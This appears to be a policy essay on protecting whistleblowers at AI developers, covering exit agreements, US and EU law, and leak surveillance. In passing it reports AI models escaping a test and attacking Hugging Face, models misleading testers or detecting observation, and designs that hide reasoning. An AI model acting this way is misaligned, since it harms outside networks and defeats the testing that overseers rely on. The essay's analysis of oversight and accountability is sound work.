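(r / a) ÷ ((1 − r) / (1 − a))

If 95% of people who suffer retaliation had reported internally first, compared with 75% of all reporters, then people who report internally first are about 6.3 times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who don't. The ratio falls to 2.1 if 90% of all reporters go inside first, and at 95% there is no difference. Nobody knows the true share, because people who win awards are not a representative sample of everyone who reports. AIWI expects the share in AI to be at least 75%. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because a company can't punish someone for speaking to a regulator if it doesn't know they did. A good anonymous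 line would give internal reporters some of the same protection.

The two findings can both be true, because the firm benefits from internal reports while the person who makes them bears the risk. AIWI points out that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, since most US technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at will. It advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. Someone who reports only inside the company also has no protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law behind the SEC's programme.

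### Which figures would show that a channel works

Companies that publish anything about their channel tend to begin with the number of reports, which is nearly meaningless without other figures because it depends on both how many breaches occur and how many of those staff notice and report. A company with 40 breaches a year of which staff report 5% gets two reports, and so does a company with four breaches of which staff report half. If the first company halves its breaches to 20 and earns enough trust that staff report 30% of them, its count triples to six even though it has become safer.

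The total number of reports also combines different kinds of complaint. OpenAI's misconduct categories include harassment, theft and leaks to the media, so its count could rise because staff were reporting colleagues who had talked to journalists. Those reports would be lateral monitoring on management's behalf, and outsiders could not tell from the increase whether anyone had raised a safety problem.

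AIWI rates companies' openness about their channels on three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, with details such as who is protected, who investigates and how to appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, including outcomes and complaints of retaliation. In June 2026, AIWI's table put OpenAI at Level 1, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral at Level 0, and no company at Level 2. Six months earlier, AIWI had welcomed Anthropic as the second company to publish a policy, so either that policy was too narrow to count or the table was out of date. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 even if the evidence it published showed that its system worked badly.

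These are the figures most worth asking for. Most of them come from AIWI's examples for Level 2, narrowed here to safety.

| Figure | What it helps to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports, separate from other reports, with the anonymous share | Whether staff use the channel for safety at all | More anonymity can mean more fear, or that frightened people have begun to report |
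| Typical and longest time to a first answer and to a decision | Whether reports lie unanswered | Hasty closures look efficient |
| Share upheld, and what changed as a result | Whether the recipient acts | A company may uphold only trivial complaints |
| Share of known reporters who left within two years, beside similar staff | Quiet retaliation | Some people leave for other reasons |
| Share of staff who know the channel and would use it, from an anonymous survey | Willingness among people who have never reported | Staff may not believe that the survey is anonymous |

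Small numbers are a problem for all but the last of these. Suppose six people report safety concerns in a year and two of them leave, at a company where 15% of staff would have left anyway. Two or more departures out of six would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so the figure proves little. Publishing it could also identify the people involved. Pooling several years helps with both problems, as does letting an outside auditor see the cases and publish only conclusions.

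Companies in other industries publish such data. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its channel through internal and external reviews, and it has informally shared some information about the channel's use in a review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If it published the results regularly, it could become the first AI developer to reach Level 2.

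A board can test the channel before real cases accumulate by having someone submit an invented but plausible report about a skipped test. The recipients know that such drills happen, but not when. The directors then see how long a reply takes, whether anyone tries to identify the sender, and whether the report reaches them.

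## Taking a safety concern outside the company

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in California learns on a Wednesday that her team will test a new model's hacking ability the following Monday. The test computers are connected to the internet, and she thinks the model could escape and damage hospital networks, much as OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. No law forbids the test. Her managers have listened to her but consider the safeguards good enough, and the internal channel may take weeks to decide. She could still go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, sign a joint letter with colleagues, or resign and say why. These options are roughly in order of how much they expose her, starting with the least.

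### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal its confidential information. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The ban on criticism covered even facts that were already public, as Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). According to the news site Vox, which broke the story, those who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

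Because the agreements were secret, the public couldn't tell what former employees' silence meant. If ten of twenty people who left had serious doubts about safety and nine of those ten signed, the public would hear from only one critic and might well assume she was an exception.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), a paper by campaigners for stronger whistleblower laws. Vox published its first article on the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then published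 company documents that gave OpenAI this power, some signed by Altman. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban also bound OpenAI.

OpenAI probably backed down so quickly because the documents were hard to dispute and it had little to lose by dropping the clause. Its current staff also had their own equity to worry about. But Bullock and Arnold point out that backing down did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms, so any other developer could still try them. Former employees' refusal to say whether they signed anything is a warning sign for outsiders.

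### Regulators and legislators

A regulator can usually keep an employee's name confidential. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC, the stock market regulator, about the company's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the awards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids companies to hinder anyone from contacting the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The complainants stayed anonymous, while the public learned that the agreements might have kept information from the government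 as well as from newspapers.

The SEC has both the money and the legal powers to run a large whistleblower programme. Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. But the programme covers securities law, and the engineer has no evidence that anyone misled investors.

The engineer would struggle to find a US agency with a clear power to stop her test. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review before release, but the review is voluntary and her model is not about to be released. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government also imposed export controls that month, which forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then rescinded the controls at the end of June.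 Federal officials can therefore act abruptly when alarmed, but they don't have to answer the engineer, and they might choose a much more drastic measure than the short delay she wants.

Members of Congress can ask questions even when nobody has broken a law, and committees can demand documents and testimony. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's agreements and later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee responsible for it. The bill, which grew out of the insiders' complaints, has not yet become law.

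Legislators may become more receptive in 2027. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats' oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that intends to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. Politicians gain from publicity in a way regulators usually don't, which is a risk for the employee. Before she hands anything over, she should agree with the legislator's office on what it may publish and who else will learn her name.

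### The press

A journalist can promise to keep a source's name secret but cannot stop the company from trying to identify the source. The story about the exit agreements led a company to change its policy within days. The press also revealed the two OpenAI employees' emails to executives, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Axios, a US news site, published a much broader story on 24 November 2026 about fears among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely. It drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). The interviewees described a split between researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether humans can guarantee control over it. Some experts were convinced that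 people could keep control of far more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training. Interviewees also said a key threat was models' ability to mislead their testers.

The number of interviews shows that the worry extends beyond one or two discontented people, but not how many interviewees saw a model do something dangerous. Twenty people who heard about the same failure at the same meeting are closer to one witness than to twenty, and readers cannot tell how many of the accounts overlap in this way. Some support comes from people who gave their names. In September, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said publicly that models are getting better at recognising when they are being watched, which makes their real behaviour harder to test.

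Acting on the concerns in the Axios story would also require more of the companies. OpenAI could drop a contract term quickly, but a developer that accepted the most worried researchers' view would have to stop training its best models. A source who wants a particular result therefore does best to bring a document and ask for something specific. But documents also make her easier to trace, because the company may know who opened them.

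### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, they objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

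The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments. The table sets them beside the nearest equivalent in late 2026.

| Commitment | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested pay | OpenAI released most former staff from its ban; California's SB 53 forbids contracts that block the reports it protects, but not every ban on criticism |
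| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but not one that reaches an independent organisation |
| Support open criticism, so that staff can raise risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets | Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic speak publicly under their own names, but at their employers' discretion |
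| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | EU law offers similar protection for reports of breaches of EU rules; SB 53 does not |

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee publish confidential material if she thinks the official routes have failed. However, the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. A developer that wants to keep its secrets therefore has a good reason to offer the independent route in the second commitment.

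A joint letter makes it harder to single out one person for punishment, but it can include only what everyone is willing to sign. This one described the obstacles to speaking at length but revealed almost nothing about any particular model or test. Its main effect was on legislation. Bullock and Arnold credit the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to persuade lawmakers and people in the industry that new protections were necessary, and the letter identified the gap in existing law that a new bill would have to fill. A joint letter would be a poor way for the engineer to stop a test on Monday, because thirteen people can rarely agree on a text that quickly.

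### Resigning in public

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but argued that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches.

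The quoted passages contain few new facts, since the failure he pointed to, OpenAI's inability to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, was already public. He added the judgement of someone who had seen the work from inside, which deserves weight because he gave up his job and was generous to the people he criticised. But readers cannot check his judgement as they could check the exit agreements. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It is unclear whether it did any of this because of him.

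Resigning also ends a person's access. Robinson can no longer see whether the promised changes happen, and the company has one fewer sceptic involved when it decides on the next launch. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, was still employed there when he wrote on social media in September that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Hubinger's statement may have helped to prompt it, but the order of events doesn't prove that. Speaking frankly about the whole industry is also easier than saying that your own team is about to run a dangerous test.

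### What the law would do for the engineer

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of danger only when they come from government employees, and that most states, with New York an exception, protect only reports of illegal conduct. Congress has tended to fill such gaps one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives several precedents, including nuclear energy in 1978.

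Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandal at Enron. The Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic has now listed its shares, so an employee who saw it tell investors that a failed safety test had gone well might have a claim. The engineer in the example has seen a risk but no fraud, so the Act may not apply.

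California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, as well as those who report inside the company. In both cases, the employee must work on critical safety risks and have reasonable cause for her belief, and the report must concern either a breach of the law's transparency rules or a danger that reaches the catastrophe threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

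SB 53 covers incidents like a model escaping its developer's control and attacking hospitals, so the engineer's protection depends on how large the incident would be. Suppose she thinks the test has a 90% chance of causing $300 million in damage and no risk to life. The expected loss is $270 million, but the incident would be well below the law's threshold. A different test might have a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, for an expected loss of only $100 million, yet a warning about it could qualify if a court considered a 5% risk material. The threshold keeps routine software faults out of the law, but it can also leave a warning about the test with the higher expected loss unprotected.

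She would be in a stronger position if the developer had promised in its safety framework never to run such tests with an internet connection. Breaking that promise could violate SB 53, and she would not need to prove that a catastrophe might follow. Anyone in her situation should read the framework before estimating the damage.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage for such a danger. Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor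 or a colleague with the power to act, but the bill would not protect a report to a journalist.

This fits the engineer's case much better. The danger is specific because she can name the test, the connection and the likely victims. It is surely also substantial, at $300 million in damage to hospitals. A general fear that AI will become uncontrollable in ten years would probably not qualify.

The phrase about an appropriate response would make her case difficult. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete those words. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any measure, however cosmetic. The engineer's managers could say that they considered her warning and added a firewall.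 The problem may be a little smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill also protects someone who *reasonably believes* that the conduct is a violation, so she would not have to prove that the firewall was inadequate. But a court would still have to decide whether her belief was reasonable, and "appropriate" has no settled meaning in this area of law.

If the company punished her, she could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. But the bill does not mention equity. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year, spends nine months out of work and loses $2 million in unvested shares. Her lost pay is $300,000, which the bill would double to $600,000.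 Unless the court also compensated her for the shares, she would still be $1.7 million worse off, leaving aside interest and other damages. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

They also found that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators, such as researchers at an organisation that tests a developer's model under a partnership. Such a researcher might discover that the developer reported only the favourable results, but the bill would not protect her because she works for the testing organisation and has no contract with the developer. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests this gap is serious. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law failed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company.

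The bill had not become law at the start of December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But on 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on moving ahead with its version of that bill, short of the 60 votes required, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November. By 1 December, Congress had not settled the final defence bill, and it was unclear whether the amendment would be included. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes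 before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals in the next one.

Congress could also take protection away. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft has its own whistleblower provisions, so its effect on the engineer would depend on whether those provisions covered at least as much as SB 53. The National Whistleblower Center (2025) and other groups had already warned Congress that overriding state AI laws would remove critical protections for whistleblowers.

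Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects workers, contractors, former staff and people who help them report, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. It covers breaches that are very likely to happen as well as those that already have. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it can also count as a breach, which might help someone whose employer has found a loophole.

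The engineer may have trouble using it. The AI Act exempts much research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and her model is unreleased. A European country's employment protections also probably would not apply to a dismissal in California. A colleague in Paris who worked on a model already on sale in Europe would have a better case. That colleague could even go to the press if she had reasonable grounds to believe the public was in imminent danger.

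Small changes to the case produce quite different answers. The table assumes that SB 53 covers the engineer's job, that Congress has passed the federal bill as introduced, and that EU law applies to her employment.

| Her report | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful test could cause $300 million in damage; she tells an authority | No | Probably | Only if the test breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
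| A lawful test could kill more than 50 people; she tells an authority | Yes, with reasonable cause | Probably | Same condition |
| The test breaks the company's published framework; she tells an authority | Probably | Only if it also poses a danger or breaks federal law | Only if it also breaches the AI Act |
| She tells a newspaper about a lawful test | No | No | Same condition, and only in an emergency or if other routes have failed or would be futile |

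These laws limit what the company may do to the engineer after she reports her concern, but none of them would automatically stop the test on Monday. A state attorney general can enforce SB 53 against a developer that breaks it, but whoever receives a report about a lawful test may have no power to act on it. The company would then have to tolerate her report, but it wouldn't have to explain itself to anyone.

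### When the company gives another reason

Even a protected employee has to show that the company punished her for speaking. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns played no part. She denies having discriminated against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but the public evidence does not establish why she was dismissed. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with the company having received an unrelated complaint in those weeks and believed it.

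Under the federal bill, an employee who claims she was dismissed for reporting a concern would have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor, even if there were others. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues go further, proposing that any punishment within 90 days of a report be presumed retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

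That presumption would help people who cannot see the company's files, but it would also count against some innocent employers. Suppose 300 people across the industry raise concerns in a year, and 1% of staff lose their jobs in any 90-day period for unrelated reasons. About three of the 300 would lose their jobs within 90 days of speaking up even if no company retaliated. This seems tolerable if the employer can rebut the presumption with records from before the report. A company that wants people to believe its account should have someone outside the management chain review the dismissal of anyone who recently raised a concern before it takes effect. An employee who expects trouble should keep a dated record of what she said, to whom, and how the company judged her work beforehand, without taking confidential files home.

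### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to stop staff from publishing any information that worries them. A description of a training method could give a competitor the results of years of work, and Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees disclose technical secrets without penalty. Publishing a security weakness before it is fixed shows thieves where to look. Some test results are also dangerous to publish, since a detailed account of how a model planned an attack could help someone carry it out. Confidentiality also lets researchers share half-formed doubts with each other without expecting them to become public.

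These are good reasons to be careful about what an employee discloses and to whom, but they don't justify keeping her concern from everyone outside the company. The engineer can tell an authority that the test machines have an internet connection and that nobody has tried the safeguards, without handing over the model's code or the attack methods. The federal bill takes this approach by protecting only reports to officials and managers. These reasons also don't justify a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret.

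The harder disagreement is about what should happen when the officials do nothing. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure if other routes have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. A company can reasonably object that an employee who misjudges the danger cannot take back what she has published. The *Right to Warn* letter proposed an independent body with the expertise and security to examine such reports. That would meet much of this objection if the body could reply within days and speak publicly if the company ignored it.

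A developer can fix its own contracts without waiting for Congress. It can state in every employment and exit agreement that the agreement does not limit reports to authorities or criticism based on public facts. It can also ensure that vested equity never depends on silence, and publish the standard text of its agreements. Former employees could then show outsiders what they had agreed to.

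## Watching staff for leaks without silencing safety warnings

An AI developer has to protect its model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), its unreleased research and its users' data, sometimes from its own employees. NDTV reported that in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. A court filing alleges that the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

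Outsiders can also get in through an employee's account. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to internal systems, including the company's main code repository. Staff can misuse users' data too. According to a leaked document reported by Chrome Unboxed, Google dismissed 18 people over "security-related issues" in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020.

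### Which records the task needs

| Record | What it can catch | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Log of who opened weights, research files or user data | Someone opening files unrelated to her work | Who looked up a test result before complaining about it |
| Alerts for bulk copying to USB drives or outside storage | Theft in progress | Harmless backups |
| Search of staff messages | Someone sending or discussing secrets | Doubts about a model, complaints about managers |
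| Flags for people who may resign | Someone gathering files before she leaves | Job plans, worries about health insurance |
| Search of a personal phone | Contacts on apps the company doesn't control | Private life, and any contact with lawyers, regulators or journalists |

The access log and the copying alerts are the most useful records against theft, because a thief has to open the weights and copy them. Messages, resignation flags and phones matter more when somebody has leaked a fact, since that can be done in conversation without copying anything. A company can therefore keep access logs and copying alerts on everyone and look at the other records only when it has a reason to suspect someone.

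A developer can also give fewer people access to sensitive work. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Restricting access doesn't require reading staff messages, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a skipped test, reducing the number of employees close enough to notice from twenty to five would cut the chance of at least one report from 71% to 27%. A sensible compromise is to tightly restrict access to a model's weights and design secrets but let many people see which safety tests took place.

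### What companies reportedly do

The February 2026 report of OpenAI's leak-finding tool rests on one unnamed source. The Decoder adds that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that answers plain-language questions using knowledge stored in Slack messages and Google Docs. This may be a clue to how the leak-finding tool works, but it is a guess that the two are the same.

If the report is right, the tool can search nearly everything that OpenAI's staff write to each other at work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, recalled receiving about ten emails in his whole time there because everything ran on Slack, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. OpenAI encourages people to raise safety concerns first in informal discussions, which take place in the same channels.

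Google's security team has looked for employees who might leave, according to The Information. One person with direct knowledge said the team flagged people who looked up the cost of COBRA, the scheme that lets Americans keep their employer's health insurance after leaving a job. The same person said that drafting a resignation letter or opening an internal checklist for departing staff could also attract the team's attention. Several current and former employees said the team had also looked at who took screenshots while running an encrypted messaging service. Washington Examiner's *Google's methods for spying on employees revealed in report* (2021) dates the account to September 2021, so Google may have changed its methods since.

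Flagging employees for behavior such as looking up insurance costs picks out mostly innocent people. Suppose that 20 of a company's 10,000 employees plan to take secrets with them, and that 80% of those 20 look up insurance costs, as do 5% of everyone else. The company would flag 16 of the 20 and 499 other people, so only about 3% of those flagged would be planning to take secrets. The rest would include anyone who looked up insurance costs because they planned to resign over safety. The flag could still justify checking whether the person has copied files in bulk, but not reading their messages.

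Meta tracked its staff for a different purpose, to teach AI models how people use computers. Its Model Capability Initiative, announced in April 2026, recorded US employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements, and took occasional screenshots. Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'* reports that the software ran on approved work apps, including Gmail and Google Chat, but not on phones, and that Meta promised to use the data "solely" for training AI. Staff could not opt out on their work laptops.

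More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in June, Meta let employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme that month and later said that taking part would be optional if it returned.

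There is no evidence that Meta used these records to look for leaks. But Meta could have recorded a complaint about a model that an employee typed into Gmail, and any colleague might then have been able to read it. Meta made a promise about what it would do with the data, and it needed access controls to make sure that everyone at the company kept to it.

### How a leak search discourages safety reports

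Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer skipped a safety test. The security team finds that 40 people had access to the facts in the article. One of them spoke to the reporter. Six others had complained about the skipped test through the internal channel or in a team discussion, so their messages match the article more closely than anyone else's.

Investigators can't tell from the search whether someone told the newspaper or her manager. An investigator who has to shorten the list will naturally begin with the people who seemed unhappy, which is reasonable because critics may well be more likely to talk to reporters. But suppose that, before anyone investigates, each of the six is five times as likely to be the source as each of the other 34. There is still a 53% chance that the source is not among the six, and each of the six has only an 8% chance.

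The same search would work on a complaint to a regulator if the company obtained the text, even though the law may protect that complaint. It could also help identify an anonymous reporter who described a document that few people had opened.

Colleagues who learn that the six were questioned, but not why, may decide to write less down. In the example of twenty employees, if each person who notices the skipped test has a 10% chance of reporting it rather than 20%, the chance of at least one report falls from 71% to 46%. If each has a 5% chance, it falls to 26%. The security team would not see these effects because its figures cover only leaks.

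How much people hold back when they are watched is uncertain. The factory workers Bernstein studied hid their better methods whenever a manager came near, which supports the idea that people conceal things from those who watch them. But they were hiding shortcuts, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone kept quiet about a danger. The managers were also in plain view, whereas a researcher does not know when someone will search her messages. Not knowing might make her more cautious, or she might forget about the monitoring most of the time.

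### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI had opened a leak investigation. *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It also reports that the company found some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

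Korbak and Balesni's work required some of their contact with Greenblatt. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team helping METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible. A search for people in touch with Greenblatt would therefore have found them whether or not they had leaked anything.

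OpenAI's side is harder to judge because the company has released few details. It told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved app but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

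Korbak said the company told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked it to remove her access nearly a year before. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. These accounts don't establish whether the company had good grounds, and colleagues can't learn from them which conduct to avoid.

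In an open letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand testimony from people in a dispute with the company, so it can't show how many staff feel that way. But frightened employees have reason not to say so publicly. A board could learn more by surveying staff anonymously, before and after a leak investigation, about whether they would put a safety concern in writing.

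OpenAI said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

An earlier case also mixed a leak inquiry with a warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that China could infiltrate the company, and shared it with board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI's Slack. The company dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives his account that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated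 to the memo. Even if he broke a rule, his security warning could still have been right, so a company should have different people judge the leak and the warning.

### Asking colleagues to report one another

A company can also ask staff to watch each other for leaks. In 2016 a Google product manager sued the company, alleging that its confidentiality rules broke California labour law and that it ran an internal "spying program" in which employees reported one another. *A Google employee is suing the company for being too confidential* (Statt, 2016) describes these claims, which give only the manager's side of the case. OpenAI's internal channel also accepts reports that someone has leaked information to the media.

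Colleagues can notice things that logs miss, such as someone photographing a screen. But they rarely know whether someone talking to an outsider has permission, or whether the outsider is a journalist, a lawyer or an evaluator. If a rule punishes people for failing to report a suspected leak, a cautious employee will report every contact she is unsure about, which is the lateral surveillance that Andrejevic described. She will also avoid hearing about a colleague's safety concern, in case the colleague later shares it outside the company.

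A narrower reporting duty would avoid much of this harm. The company could require staff to report copying of weights, user data or secret designs, but not conversations about safety or contact with a regulator. The drawback is that the company would hear about fewer ordinary leaks to the press.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A leak search needs a written purpose. The company might allow searches for stolen weights, design secrets and user data, but forbid searches for the source of an embarrassing story that contains none of these. It would then have to tolerate some leaks it dislikes. It also needs to tell staff what they may say to outsiders. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the dismissed researchers asking OpenAI for such rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

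Anthropic has told its staff fairly clearly that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of models). The exception protects valuable secrets, but an architecture can itself be dangerous. The OpenAI researchers, for example, were worried about designs that would hide a model's reasoning. A company that forbids staff to discuss designs with evaluators should therefore let them take such concerns to a director.

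Someone outside the security team should approve any search of messages. This could be a compliance officer, or an outside director when the leak embarrasses senior executives. Waiting for approval could give a thief time to escape, so security staff should be able to block an account and preserve its records immediately. They should not be able to read messages until the approver agrees. The approver will need enough technical knowledge to refuse a weak request, or approval will become automatic.

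A company can protect some reports by keeping the internal channel's files, and messages to lawyers and regulators, out of the search tool. It can't easily exclude a concern that someone raised in a team discussion, because the tool has to scan the message to recognise it. A reviewer outside the security team could remove such messages from the results before investigators see them. This would make the search take longer. The reviewer would also need the power to pass on anything that contains stolen material, because a thief might disguise a message as a safety concern.

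Staff should know in advance which records the company keeps and when it may search them, although a thief can use this information to avoid being caught on work devices. The company should also tell people that it searched their messages, but only after the case closes, because a guilty person who knew earlier could destroy evidence. Some innocent people will be upset to learn they were searched. After the document leaked, a Google spokesperson said the company tells its employees the number and outcome of its investigations into misuse of data, which gives staff some idea of how often they happen without naming anyone.

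An audit log should record who ran each search, why, whose messages it returned and what happened to them. Directors could use the log to check whether people who had recently raised safety concerns appear in search results more often than others with the same access. This check takes up directors' time. The log is also a list of suspects that someone could misuse, so few people should be able to open it.

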